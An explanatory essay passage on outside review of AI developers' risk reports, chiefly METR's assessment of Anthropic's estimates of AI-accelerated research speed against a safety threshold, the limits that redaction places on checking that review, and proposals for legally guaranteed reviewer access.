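Outside reviewers can help by checking the argument for a conclusion as well as whether the conclusion is right. METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, agreed with the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

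In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of about 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

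METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but didn't mention how easily the true figure could be above two. This mild overprecision mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress.

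Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. None of this shows that hope for an alignment agenda influenced the August report. The estimate concerned the speed of research, and a company could have other reasons to prefer a lower figure.

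Outside reviewers can forecast badly too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, even though its members had no product to defend. It helped that they saw the company's data and were willing to change their minds.

Other people can't easily check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic could also decline METR's requests for data.

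Reviewers of an earlier Anthropic report acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Honest overconfidence is an easier problem, because a hopeful company has less reason to hide the evidence that would correct it. But if a review depends on the company's permission, the company may end it when the findings are bad. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. A law could go further and give reviewers access that a company can't withdraw, and a confidential way to show a second group of reviewers evidence the public can't see.
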